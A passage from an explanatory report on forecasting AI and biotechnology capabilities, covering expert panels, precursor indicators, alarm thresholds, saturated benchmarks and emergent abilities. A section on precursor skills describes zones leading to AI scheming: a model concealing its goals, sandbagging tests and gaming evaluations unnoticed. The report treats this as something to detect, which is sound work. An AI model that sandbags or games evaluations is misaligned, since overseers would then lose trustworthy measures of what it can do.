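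Participants' opinions differed widely. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.15 in the first round of the 2017 scan. Wintle and colleagues call this substantial and highly significant, but the significance test only rules out an absence of agreement. The median correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11. Averaging makes the scores much more reliable. The published figures cover 210 pairs of participants, or 21 people, and the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of averages suggests that a similar panel's average scores would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.7. The two panels would probably agree on the clear favourites and differ on many of the issues near the cutoff.

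In 2020, 11 of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 after the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. However, 13 of the 38 participants could not attend the workshop, so some of the movement must have come from the change in who scored the issues.

### Three ways to add up the same scores

Both teams converted the scores before averaging them, and a small invented example shows why. Three experts score issues A, B and C.

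| Issue | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mean score | Median rank | Mean z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40 | 50 | 330 | 2 | 0.37 |
| B | 300 | 60 | 70 | 143 | 1 | 0.56 |
| C | 100 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 3 | −0.93 |

A ranks first by mean score, although two of the three experts prefer B. Expert 1 uses most of the scale and the others use only the bottom of it, so expert 1 in effect decides the result alone. If we convert each expert's scores to ranks, B comes first for two experts and second for the other, so its median rank is 1.

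Ranks treat all gaps as equal. Expert 1 would contribute the same ranks if A had scored 301 instead of 900. The bioengineering teams therefore used z-scores, which keep the relative size of the gaps:

z = (score − the expert's own mean) / the expert's own standard deviation.

Expert 1's scores have a mean of 433 and a standard deviation of 416, so A gets a z-score of 1.12. Expert 2's scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, so B gets exactly 1. B again has the highest average across the three experts. However, standardising removes any difference in general level between experts, so an expert who thinks the whole list is unimportant can no longer express that.

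### How the issues turned out

Kemp and colleagues briefly followed up on the 2017 list. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. Researchers in a 2018 study had raised the efficiency of photosynthesis by 17%, and field-grown plants produced about 20% more biomass. Military funding for bioengineering had remained substantial. The list had also included "platform technologies to address emerging disease pandemics", and many of the candidate vaccines against COVID-19 came from platforms built for other diseases.

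The platform example was an impressive choice of topic, but Wintle and colleagues put it among the issues that would matter most after more than ten years, and the pandemic arrived about two years after publication. A health ministry that set its priorities by the time bands would have addressed this issue last.

These are four issues out of 20, picked by a team that included some of the original authors, so they do not give a hit rate. Kemp and colleagues suggest a systematic review of accuracy. Reviewers would first have to decide what counts as arrival for an issue like "shifting ownership models in biotechnology", which has no deadline or defining event.

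Some evidence from other fields is encouraging. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-running Delphi on health care that judged 14 of 18 issues accurate, and conservation scans that identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public took notice. Successes remembered afterwards are a biased sample, though. Wintle and colleagues describe Delphi's record as mixed, and report the criticism that it presents opinion as systematic prediction and makes people overconfident in the result. They recommend trend analysis where the event is precisely defined and past data exist.

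### LEAP, a standing panel on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and use forecasts, keeps a permanent panel on AI, whereas the groups in scans like those above disperse after producing one list. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the panel, known as LEAP. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. FRI chose people whom policy makers would be likely to consult. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up the panel (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

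Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys as the experts for comparison. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government tournament for forecasting world politics. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the second survey drew answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

Each survey, or wave, has a theme. The second was about AI in science, and the fourth was about using AI to develop AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote down their reasons.

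For many quantities, LEAP asks respondents for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, the values they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. One question was what share of American working hours would involve help from generative AI by 2030. The median expert's 50th percentile was 18%, and the panel's 25th percentile was 9%.

That question also shows how hard anchoring is to avoid. Respondents saw a current figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%. To prevent anchoring, Hemming and colleagues advise convenors to hold back such background data until after the first estimates. But forecasters who don't know the current figure may waste most of their effort guessing it.

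The advantage of a standing panel is that the same people can answer the same question again. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2019 about machines that can do almost all human tasks. A fresh sample gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060, compared with 2058 in a 2016 survey. Among 49 people who answered both times, the year moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for this change to be statistically significant, but comparing two separate samples could not have shown whether individuals had changed their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that LEAP first repeated one of its own questions in its eighth wave.

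An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability experts gave that scenario, but the question didn't measure that probability. A forecaster certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another who sees a 23% chance of unmistakably rapid progress might answer 0%, because the most likely outcome is that nobody chooses that description.

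*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on an online forum, describes the problem. The institute asked what the panel would say because it wanted a question it could score later, and "was progress rapid?" has no definite answer. The institute corrected the wording of its report and maintained that the main findings stood. The post recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored, which seems the better design.

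### Who should sit on the panel

Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations help to find candidates but are very weak predictors of who will give good estimates. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but a convenor seldom has that information. Groups improve only slightly beyond 6 to 12 members, so Hemming and colleagues recommend a varied group of 10 to 20, about as many as NTI consults for its scans of AI in the life sciences.

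For questions that are already well defined, the choice between specialists and generalists may matter less than one would expect. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists did not differ systematically from one another, although agreement does not show that their forecasts are accurate. Background can also matter in ways a convenor would not expect. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level machines in about half the time that those with degrees from North America did.

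Someone outside a field is unlikely to know of a technique that only a few laboratories have tried, so it makes sense for specialists to propose the issues and a mixed group to judge them. The 2017 scan similarly gave each shortlisted issue to investigators from outside the topic.

### What to ask them for

A convenor has to choose between novelty and importance, because the best-known dangers are often the largest. Wintle and colleagues left out extreme risks from small malicious groups because the field had already discussed them widely, and they stress that their list is not meant to show which issues are most important. A government that read the list as a ranking of threats would underrate the risks it leaves out.

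The panels mostly chose familiar topics, even though novelty was a criterion. On average, 69% of participants in the 2020 scan had already heard of each issue on the final list, compared with 71% for the shortlist. One reason may be that a single suitability score lets high impact make up for low novelty. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for separate scores but decided that the extra work for participants would bring little benefit. For a scan of AI, separate scores are probably worth the extra work, at least for the shortlist. A new technique with uncertain effects and a familiar danger that is getting closer could receive the same combined score, though the first needs investigation and the second needs preparation.

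Experts can score or rank issues quickly, even vague ones, but nobody can check those answers later. If a question has a deadline and a clear test of what counts as yes, experts can instead give a probability that can be checked against the outcome. A team can use both methods by ranking a long list first and then turning the highest-ranked issues into questions with deadlines.

The probabilities experts give depend heavily on how the question is worded. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers how likely human-level machines were within 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked others in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both questions concern the same beliefs, yet the second produced timelines 57% shorter. A panel's organizer can put each version to half of the panel and report the difference, which gives readers some idea of how reliable the numbers are.

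### Keeping a minority warning in view

If 24 of 27 experts give a development a 2% chance of happening within a year and the other three give it 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is about 8%. A reader who sees only the median or the mean will not know that three experts think the development is more likely than not, and those three may be the only ones on the panel who have seen the technique work.

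Publishing the spread of experts' forecasts shows disagreement that a median alone would conceal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to make up more than half of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every individual second-round estimate beside the combined one, and removing an outlier only when it is plainly impossible.

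Organizers can also appoint dissenters. Kemp and colleagues secretly asked two participants to propose speculative issues. Four of the pair's nine proposals reached the final list, compared with 20 of the 83 issues overall. Proposals of average quality would do this well about one time in seven, so the result is only suggestive. But the pair had been asked for unlikely ideas, so even an average success rate would have been a reason to keep the role.

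Z-scores already let a convinced expert raise an issue's ranking. If one participant in a panel of 27 gives a single issue 1,000 points and each of the other 69 issues one point, the favored issue's z-score on that participant's sheet is about 8.2, which adds 0.3 to its panel average. That can be enough to move it from just below the middle of the list onto a shortlist of the top half. The same tactic works for a pet topic, so a right of rescue like the one in the 2017 scan is a more open way to give a convinced expert influence. The member has to ask for the issue by name, and the panel hears the reasons before it votes again.

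## Choosing precursor indicators and setting the alarm level

Expert panels give answers only periodically, so a scanning team needs precursor indicators to watch in between. These are measurable developments that normally have to come before the capability of concern.

The team finds indicators by working backwards from a capability it worries about, such as an AI system finishing a software project of several weeks without help. Such a system would have to write working code, keep to a plan for days, fix its own mistakes, and do so at a price somebody would pay. Current models already write code well, so the team looks for a way to measure each of the other requirements. It then decides how far a measurement has to move before the team raises an alarm.

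### Bottlenecks in biology

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a version of this method for synthetic biology in 2018, at the request of the Department of Defense and other agencies. Because dates for future capabilities are hard to predict, the committee concentrated on what was possible at the time. It then identified the bottlenecks and barriers, the gaps in knowledge and technique that still impeded misuse. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis, Imperiale and Berger, 2024) describes the four factors in the committee's framework: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and what defenders could do about it. The committee used these factors to rank capabilities relative to one another. Recreating known disease-causing viruses came near the top,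 and altering human populations with gene drives came last.

One item was harmful change to the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body. The main bottleneck in 2018 was a lack of knowledge, for instance about how introduced microbes settle in a human host. Progress on that question is therefore an indicator that the technology is becoming more usable. When DiEuliis and colleagues returned to the subject six years later, researchers had removed several of the bottlenecks, and American regulators had approved two microbiome treatments. But most treatments lasted two weeks at best and required high, regular doses, so the barrier to use as a weapon could remain, and a team that tracked only the science would have overestimated the danger.

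The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) examines AI models trained on biological data. According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the report recommends an if-then approach instead of blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. In this approach, experts name a development in advance and agree on what they will do if it occurs.

*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) notes that the committee treats biological data as the leading indicator of new AI capabilities, and that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structure. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) summarises the committee's assessment that AI tools could design single molecules but not a transmissible agent with epidemic potential, partly because there was little good data linking genetic sequences to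 traits such as transmissibility. An entry on a watch list might therefore read: if somebody assembles a large, reliable dataset of this kind, reassess what a model trained on it could do.

Such a dataset could give a long warning, because people must collect the data before anyone can train a model on it. Laboratory production is a separate bottleneck, so the dataset's appearance would not mean that anyone could build what the model designed. Better automated laboratories would be the precursor to watch for that bottleneck, because they could reduce the skilled work of building and testing a design.

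### Milestones that unlock others

Biologists can often say which step is holding them up, but AI researchers disagree about what current systems lack. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to combine the AI researchers' views. It names its indicators after the birds that miners once took underground to detect bad air.

Experts begin by naming milestones on the way to the capability of concern. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, because that question lies outside those researchers' expertise. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress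 on B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only path to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone identified precursor indicators, or "canaries", from interviews in which 25 experts had described what keeps machine learning from human-level performance. One is flexible memory, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. On their map, it leads to continual learning and to revising old interpretations when new information arrives. If flexible memory improved, a scanner should expect models that keep learning after release.

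Another indicator, further back on the map, is the ability to represent an input as separate parts that a system can recombine. This ability leads to flexible memory as well as to grammar, concept formation and mathematical reasoning. Progress on it would give an earlier but vaguer warning, because so many capabilities follow from it.

The milestones came from interviews, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows between them themselves and call the map "far from definitive". Language models have since become very good at mathematics, but researchers never agreed on when models gained the recombinable representations that were supposed to come first. The models may have acquired them without anyone noticing, or mathematics may not have required them. In either case, a scanner needs to specify a test for each canary when naming it.

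Cremer and Whittlestone expect narrower questions to produce more reliable maps. In their example about election manipulation, a team would interview people who run online influence campaigns. If the interviewees said that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, the team would monitor conversational skill. The method still depends on some delay between a canary and the capability it unlocks, and in some cases there may be very little. Publishing a good map could also speed up development of the capability by showing researchers what to work on.

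### Skills that a model cannot do without

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, 2024) sets a stricter condition by defining a precursory capability as a "but for" skill, without which the later capability is impossible. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear safety engineers use to analyse how an accident could unfold. The paper compares these skills to those of a thief, who has to be able to hold tools before learning to pick locks, and to pick locks before breaking into a vault.

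One approach is to arrange precursor skills in zones that lead up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. One example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. In the early zones, the system can reason about itself and recognise that others can affect it. Further along, it can work out that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Later, it can lie about its capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In the last zone, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

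The ability to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, is a particularly useful indicator. A model that has this ability is not necessarily scheming, but its low scores on other tests may understate what it can do. A team that sees this indicator rise should reconsider every recent finding that a model lacked some dangerous ability.

If a skill is indispensable to a later capability, a model without the skill can't have that capability, but a model with it may still lack other things the capability requires. "But for" skills are therefore more useful for ruling out a capability than for warning that it is close. Even ruling it out is uncertain, because evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks a skill, and the model may get the missing skill from a tool or another AI system.

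Pistillo and Stix present the scheming example as an illustration and recommend that a full version show the causal links as a network. AI companies already list some early steps towards autonomy, such as self-replication, but each has its own list, and the items do not necessarily cause one another. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) argues that a common set would give all developers the same early-warning signs. Evaluators test all these skills from the outside, although some researchers also look for precursors in a model's internal circuits.

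### Indicators for settling a disagreement

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the RAND Corporation published in April 2026, lists indicators in five domains: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and capabilities that affect national security. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

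RAND chose most of these domains because each bears on a question forecasters disagree about. For example, some expect larger training runs to keep producing better models, while others expect diminishing returns. Results from the most expensive runs should gradually show who is right. The table is therefore more useful for revising a general view of AI progress than for predicting a particular capability.

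One indicator is the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI systems substantially automate. A rise would suggest that AI is speeding up its own development, in which case forecasts based on the old pace would be too slow. RAND's report gives an example alarm level: if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines.

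Whether this alarm has already gone off depends on the definition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the 26%. The code figure is well above 50%, while the research and development figure is well below it, so a team has to decide what it is counting before it chooses a level. A rise as fast as the one from February to August would also be easy to miss in an annual review.

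### Early signs and direct measurements

Input indicators measure what goes into making AI systems, and output indicators measure what those systems can do. The lead times below are rough judgements based on the usual order of events, since nobody has measured them systematically.

| Indicator | Likely lead time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (input) | Months to years, because companies buy chips and build sites before training | Trends are fairly steady, but more computing power does not guarantee a new ability |
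| Investment (input) | Often years | Reflects what investors expect, and they can all be wrong together |
| Share of AI research done by AI (input) | Probably months | Bears directly on the pace of progress, but outsiders depend on figures from the companies |
| Task scores (output) | Months at best, and none if the capability is already in private use | Measure ability directly, until developers train for the test or models reach the top of its scale |

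RAND's report rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals. The rating measures how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict when a given capability will arrive.

The share of research done by AI is an unusual indicator because it reflects what today's models can do and also affects the development of the next ones. RAND considers it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and recommends that laboratories develop standardised ways to measure it. A laboratory may hesitate to do so alone because a high figure could attract regulators.

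A team can use inputs, such as chip orders, to decide how closely to watch a field, and outputs, such as task scores, to decide whether a particular capability is near. If chip orders double, for example, the team might check the relevant task scores every month instead of twice a year.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a capability will arrive within a year, and an indicator fires in 80% of cases where the capability arrives and 20% of cases where it does not. In 100 such cases, the indicator would fire in 8 of the 10 where the capability arrives and 18 of the 90 where it does not. The capability would therefore arrive in 8 of the 26 cases where the indicator fires, so a firing raises the probability from 10% to about 31%.

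Odds make it easier to try other figures:

odds after firing = odds before × (hit rate / false-alarm rate).

The odds start at 1 to 9, and seeing the indicator multiplies them by 80/20, or 4, which gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the indicator is absent, the probability falls to about 2.7%, because only 2 of the 74 unflagged developments arrived.

The experts' starting estimate matters as much as the indicator. If the indicator fired, an estimate of 2% would rise to only about 8%, while an estimate of 30% would rise to 63%.

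A second indicator with the same rates would raise the probability from 31% to 64% if its errors were independent of the first one's. They usually are not, because a wave of investment can push up several measures at once. Among cases where the first indicator has fired, the second might also fire in 90% of those where arrival follows and 60% of those where it does not. The second firing would then raise the probability only from 31% to 40%.

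### Where to set the level

Most indicators are continuous measures, such as a score or a sum of money, so the team has to choose the value at which the alarm goes off. A lower value catches more arrivals but also produces more false alarms. The invented figures below show three settings of the same indicator, again with a 10% chance of arrival.

| Alarm level | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after firing | Probability after silence | Misses per 100 cases | False alarms per 100 cases |
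|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 50% | 17% | 1.1% | 0.5 | 45 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% | 2 | 18 |
| High | 40% | 4% | 53% | 6.5% | 6 | 3.6 |

The best alarm level depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Moving from the middle level to the low one prevents 1.5 misses per 100 cases but adds 27 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. The middle level is better than the high one if a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad.

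Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because they would rather spend slightly too much on monitoring than miss an important development. That is sensible if an alarm leads only to a closer look, which takes a few days of work. If an alarm would lead to burdensome restrictions, the team needs a higher alarm level or further evidence. RAND's researchers are wary of any automatic response.

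When a measure is rising, a lower alarm level gives an earlier warning. In METR's January 2026 analysis, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled every 89 days. At that rate, halving the alarm level adds 89 days of lead time.

Nobody has reliable hit rates for AI indicators, because too few capabilities have arrived to estimate them well. If an indicator fired before four of five past arrivals, its observed hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Even if the false-alarm rate were known to be 20%, the probability of an arrival after the indicator fires could be as low as 14% or as high as 36%. A team should publish this range with the central figure, and keep a full record of when the indicator fires and when it doesn't, so that the estimate can improve.

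### Another route, or a better score

An indicator can fail because the capability arrives by a route it doesn't cover. A team that watched only the size of training runs would have had no warning of the gains from prompting language models to work step by step, which required no new training. Suppose half of all arrivals come by some other route, and the indicator fires before those only at its chance rate of 20%. Its overall hit rate then drops from 80% to 50%. If it fires, the probability rises from 10% to only 22%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 6.5% instead of 2.7%. To limit this problem, the team can ask a panel how else the capability might arrive and choose an indicator for each plausible route.

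Developers can also raise a model's score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. RAND's researchers cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, 57% of the time, which raises the suspicion that the model had seen the test during training. In another case, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released to the public.

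Such tuning makes the indicator fire without the capability. If it increases the false-alarm rate in the example from 20% to 40%, a firing raises the probability only to 18%. A developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly if a high score brings extra rules, and the indicator will then miss more arrivals. Private test questions and outside evaluators help against both problems.

### When the scale runs out

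A saturated test also stops working as an indicator. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, too close together to show further progress.

Newer tests can become saturated even faster. RAND's table lists FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, among the tasks on which models were still well below experts. When the benchmark's hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier by September 2026. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

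METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. This measure was supposed to stay useful for longer, because task length has no natural maximum. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
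| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's January 2026 table, which predates a March correction that lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

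To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on a handful of results. In a simplified example, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model that passes eight out of ten 16-hour tasks has odds of 4 to 1, so it should reach even odds, the 50% point, at 64 hours. If it had passed nine, the odds would be 9 to 1 and the 50% point would be 144 hours. One more success would more than double the estimate, which equals over three months of progress at the rate METR reported in January.

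The limit affects alarms that people have already proposed. RAND's report suggests that planners reconsider longer timelines once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, five times the length at which METR's readings become unreliable. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach 80 hours around October 2026. With the four-month doubling time that Anthropic reported in June, it would get there around the end of the year. Even then, a 50% success rate on METR's tasks would not show that a model can reliably finish a real project, which is usually less clearly defined.

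Later readings have not solved the problem. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but said they were not robust, and it does not appear to have published any for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

METR could add longer tasks, but this is expensive because skilled people may have to spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. Meanwhile, a team could use the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In the simplified example, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it would remain measurable for two more doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Individual fields have separate measures, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks.

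Until a better scale exists, the team should record such a reading as "off the scale" rather than "no alarm". In the worked example, the absence of an alarm lowered the probability of arrival from 10% to 2.7% only because the indicator would have fired before most arrivals. If it can no longer do so, the absence of an alarm is no reason to lower the estimate.

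## Predicting a jump from smaller models and from inside a training run

A capability jump is a gain much larger than the trend in test scores would suggest, so a forecaster who extends that trend will miss it. AI developers can look beyond published scores by studying small models before they train a large one and by taking measurements during the training run. Researchers have tried to predict jumps from both, although they still disagree about how many of the jumps are real.

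### The dispute over emergent abilities

The pre-training loss of language models, a measure of how badly they predict the next token (a word or part of a word), falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add computing power. Scores on particular tasks don't always follow such a curve.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

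Even a model's developers could misjudge such a case. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters, without the redesign GPT-3's developers had proposed.

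Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable.

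### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, all of them have to be right, and a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another no more likely. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, then

chance of completing the task = *p*^*n*.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step task | Fifty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
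| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 99%, the model goes from usually failing the ten-step task to nearly always completing it. At 90%, it still almost never completes the fifty-step task. An evaluator who scores only complete answers may also miss early progress entirely. A model with 50% accuracy per step would complete about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test with 100 tasks.

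Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the smaller models scored better than chance.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. An attacker who must complete ten steps to break into a network gains little from a model that usually gets eight of them right. But a scanning team that measures single steps can predict the jump. A model needs about 93% accuracy per step to complete a ten-step task half the time, and the team can estimate when the trend will reach that level. The true date may be earlier, because mistakes tend to come in clusters and a model that checks its work can correct some of them, so it will complete more tasks than its per-step accuracy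 implies.

### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right.

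Later results are mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one model family's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they scored the probability the models gave to each option. Other researchers scored probabilities on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, and on a test of everyday reasoning, and still found jumps.

Some abilities may also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if they have enough layers. A model with too few layers will fail however its answers are scored.

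Chance also affects whether and when a model gains an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines small Pythia models, with ten versions of each size that started from different random values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the smallest sizes, some versions learned it and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned it, but at different points in training. The share of runs that gain an ability can therefore rise gradually with size, even though each run either has it or lacks it. A chart with only one model per size would show a jump at a size that depends partly on chance.

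Scoring rules probably explain many, but not all, of the published jumps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence", which in other sciences refers to a new internal organisation that need not appear abruptly. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make jumps easier to forecast.

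### Fine-tuning small models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a jump when every available model still performs at chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more training examples, even weaker models begin to succeed.

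The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a series of weak models on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount, find the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit a curve through these points and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The curve has the form

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*,

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, and the data determine *k*, *α* and *C*.

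Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open-weight models. They fitted the curve to training snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, which could do almost nothing on the four chosen tests, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Then they removed the stronger snapshots to see how early the forecast would have worked. The last column below converts the result into time, using Bengio and colleagues' finding that training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

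| Test | Subject | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the best model used in the forecast | Approximate lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Expert knowledge | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times | 5 months |

The actual lead would be shorter, roughly two to eight months, because better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. Snell and colleagues consider their results far short of OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which used models trained with a thousandth of its computation. But OpenAI was predicting an ability that its smaller models already had to some degree.

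With all the 3-billion-parameter snapshots included, each forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true value. A nat is a unit of loss, and a fall of 0.1 means that the model gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 and APPS, a difficult programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear once loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, which they translated into a model of 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 nats could make the predicted model size two or three times too large or too small. Checking the forecast would require a larger model trained on the same data.

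Forecasts from even weaker snapshots failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly missed even though an earlier one had succeeded. The lead times in the table count from the earliest successful forecast, but a forecaster could not have known at the time that it would succeed.

All four tests also involved abilities that larger models were known to have, so the experiment measured how well the method predicts when a jump will happen, but not how often it predicts one that never comes. The method might also fail for models trained by distillation, or for agents that have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on one task may help less in those cases.

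*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a related approach without fine-tuning. The researchers give models partial hints so that small models get some problems right, then fit one formula that predicts performance from both computing power and the amount of hinting. To test it, they fit the formula on only the smallest models and predict how larger ones will do without hints. The work has the same gap, because the researchers excluded every case in which even the largest model scored zero without hints.

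### Trends across public models

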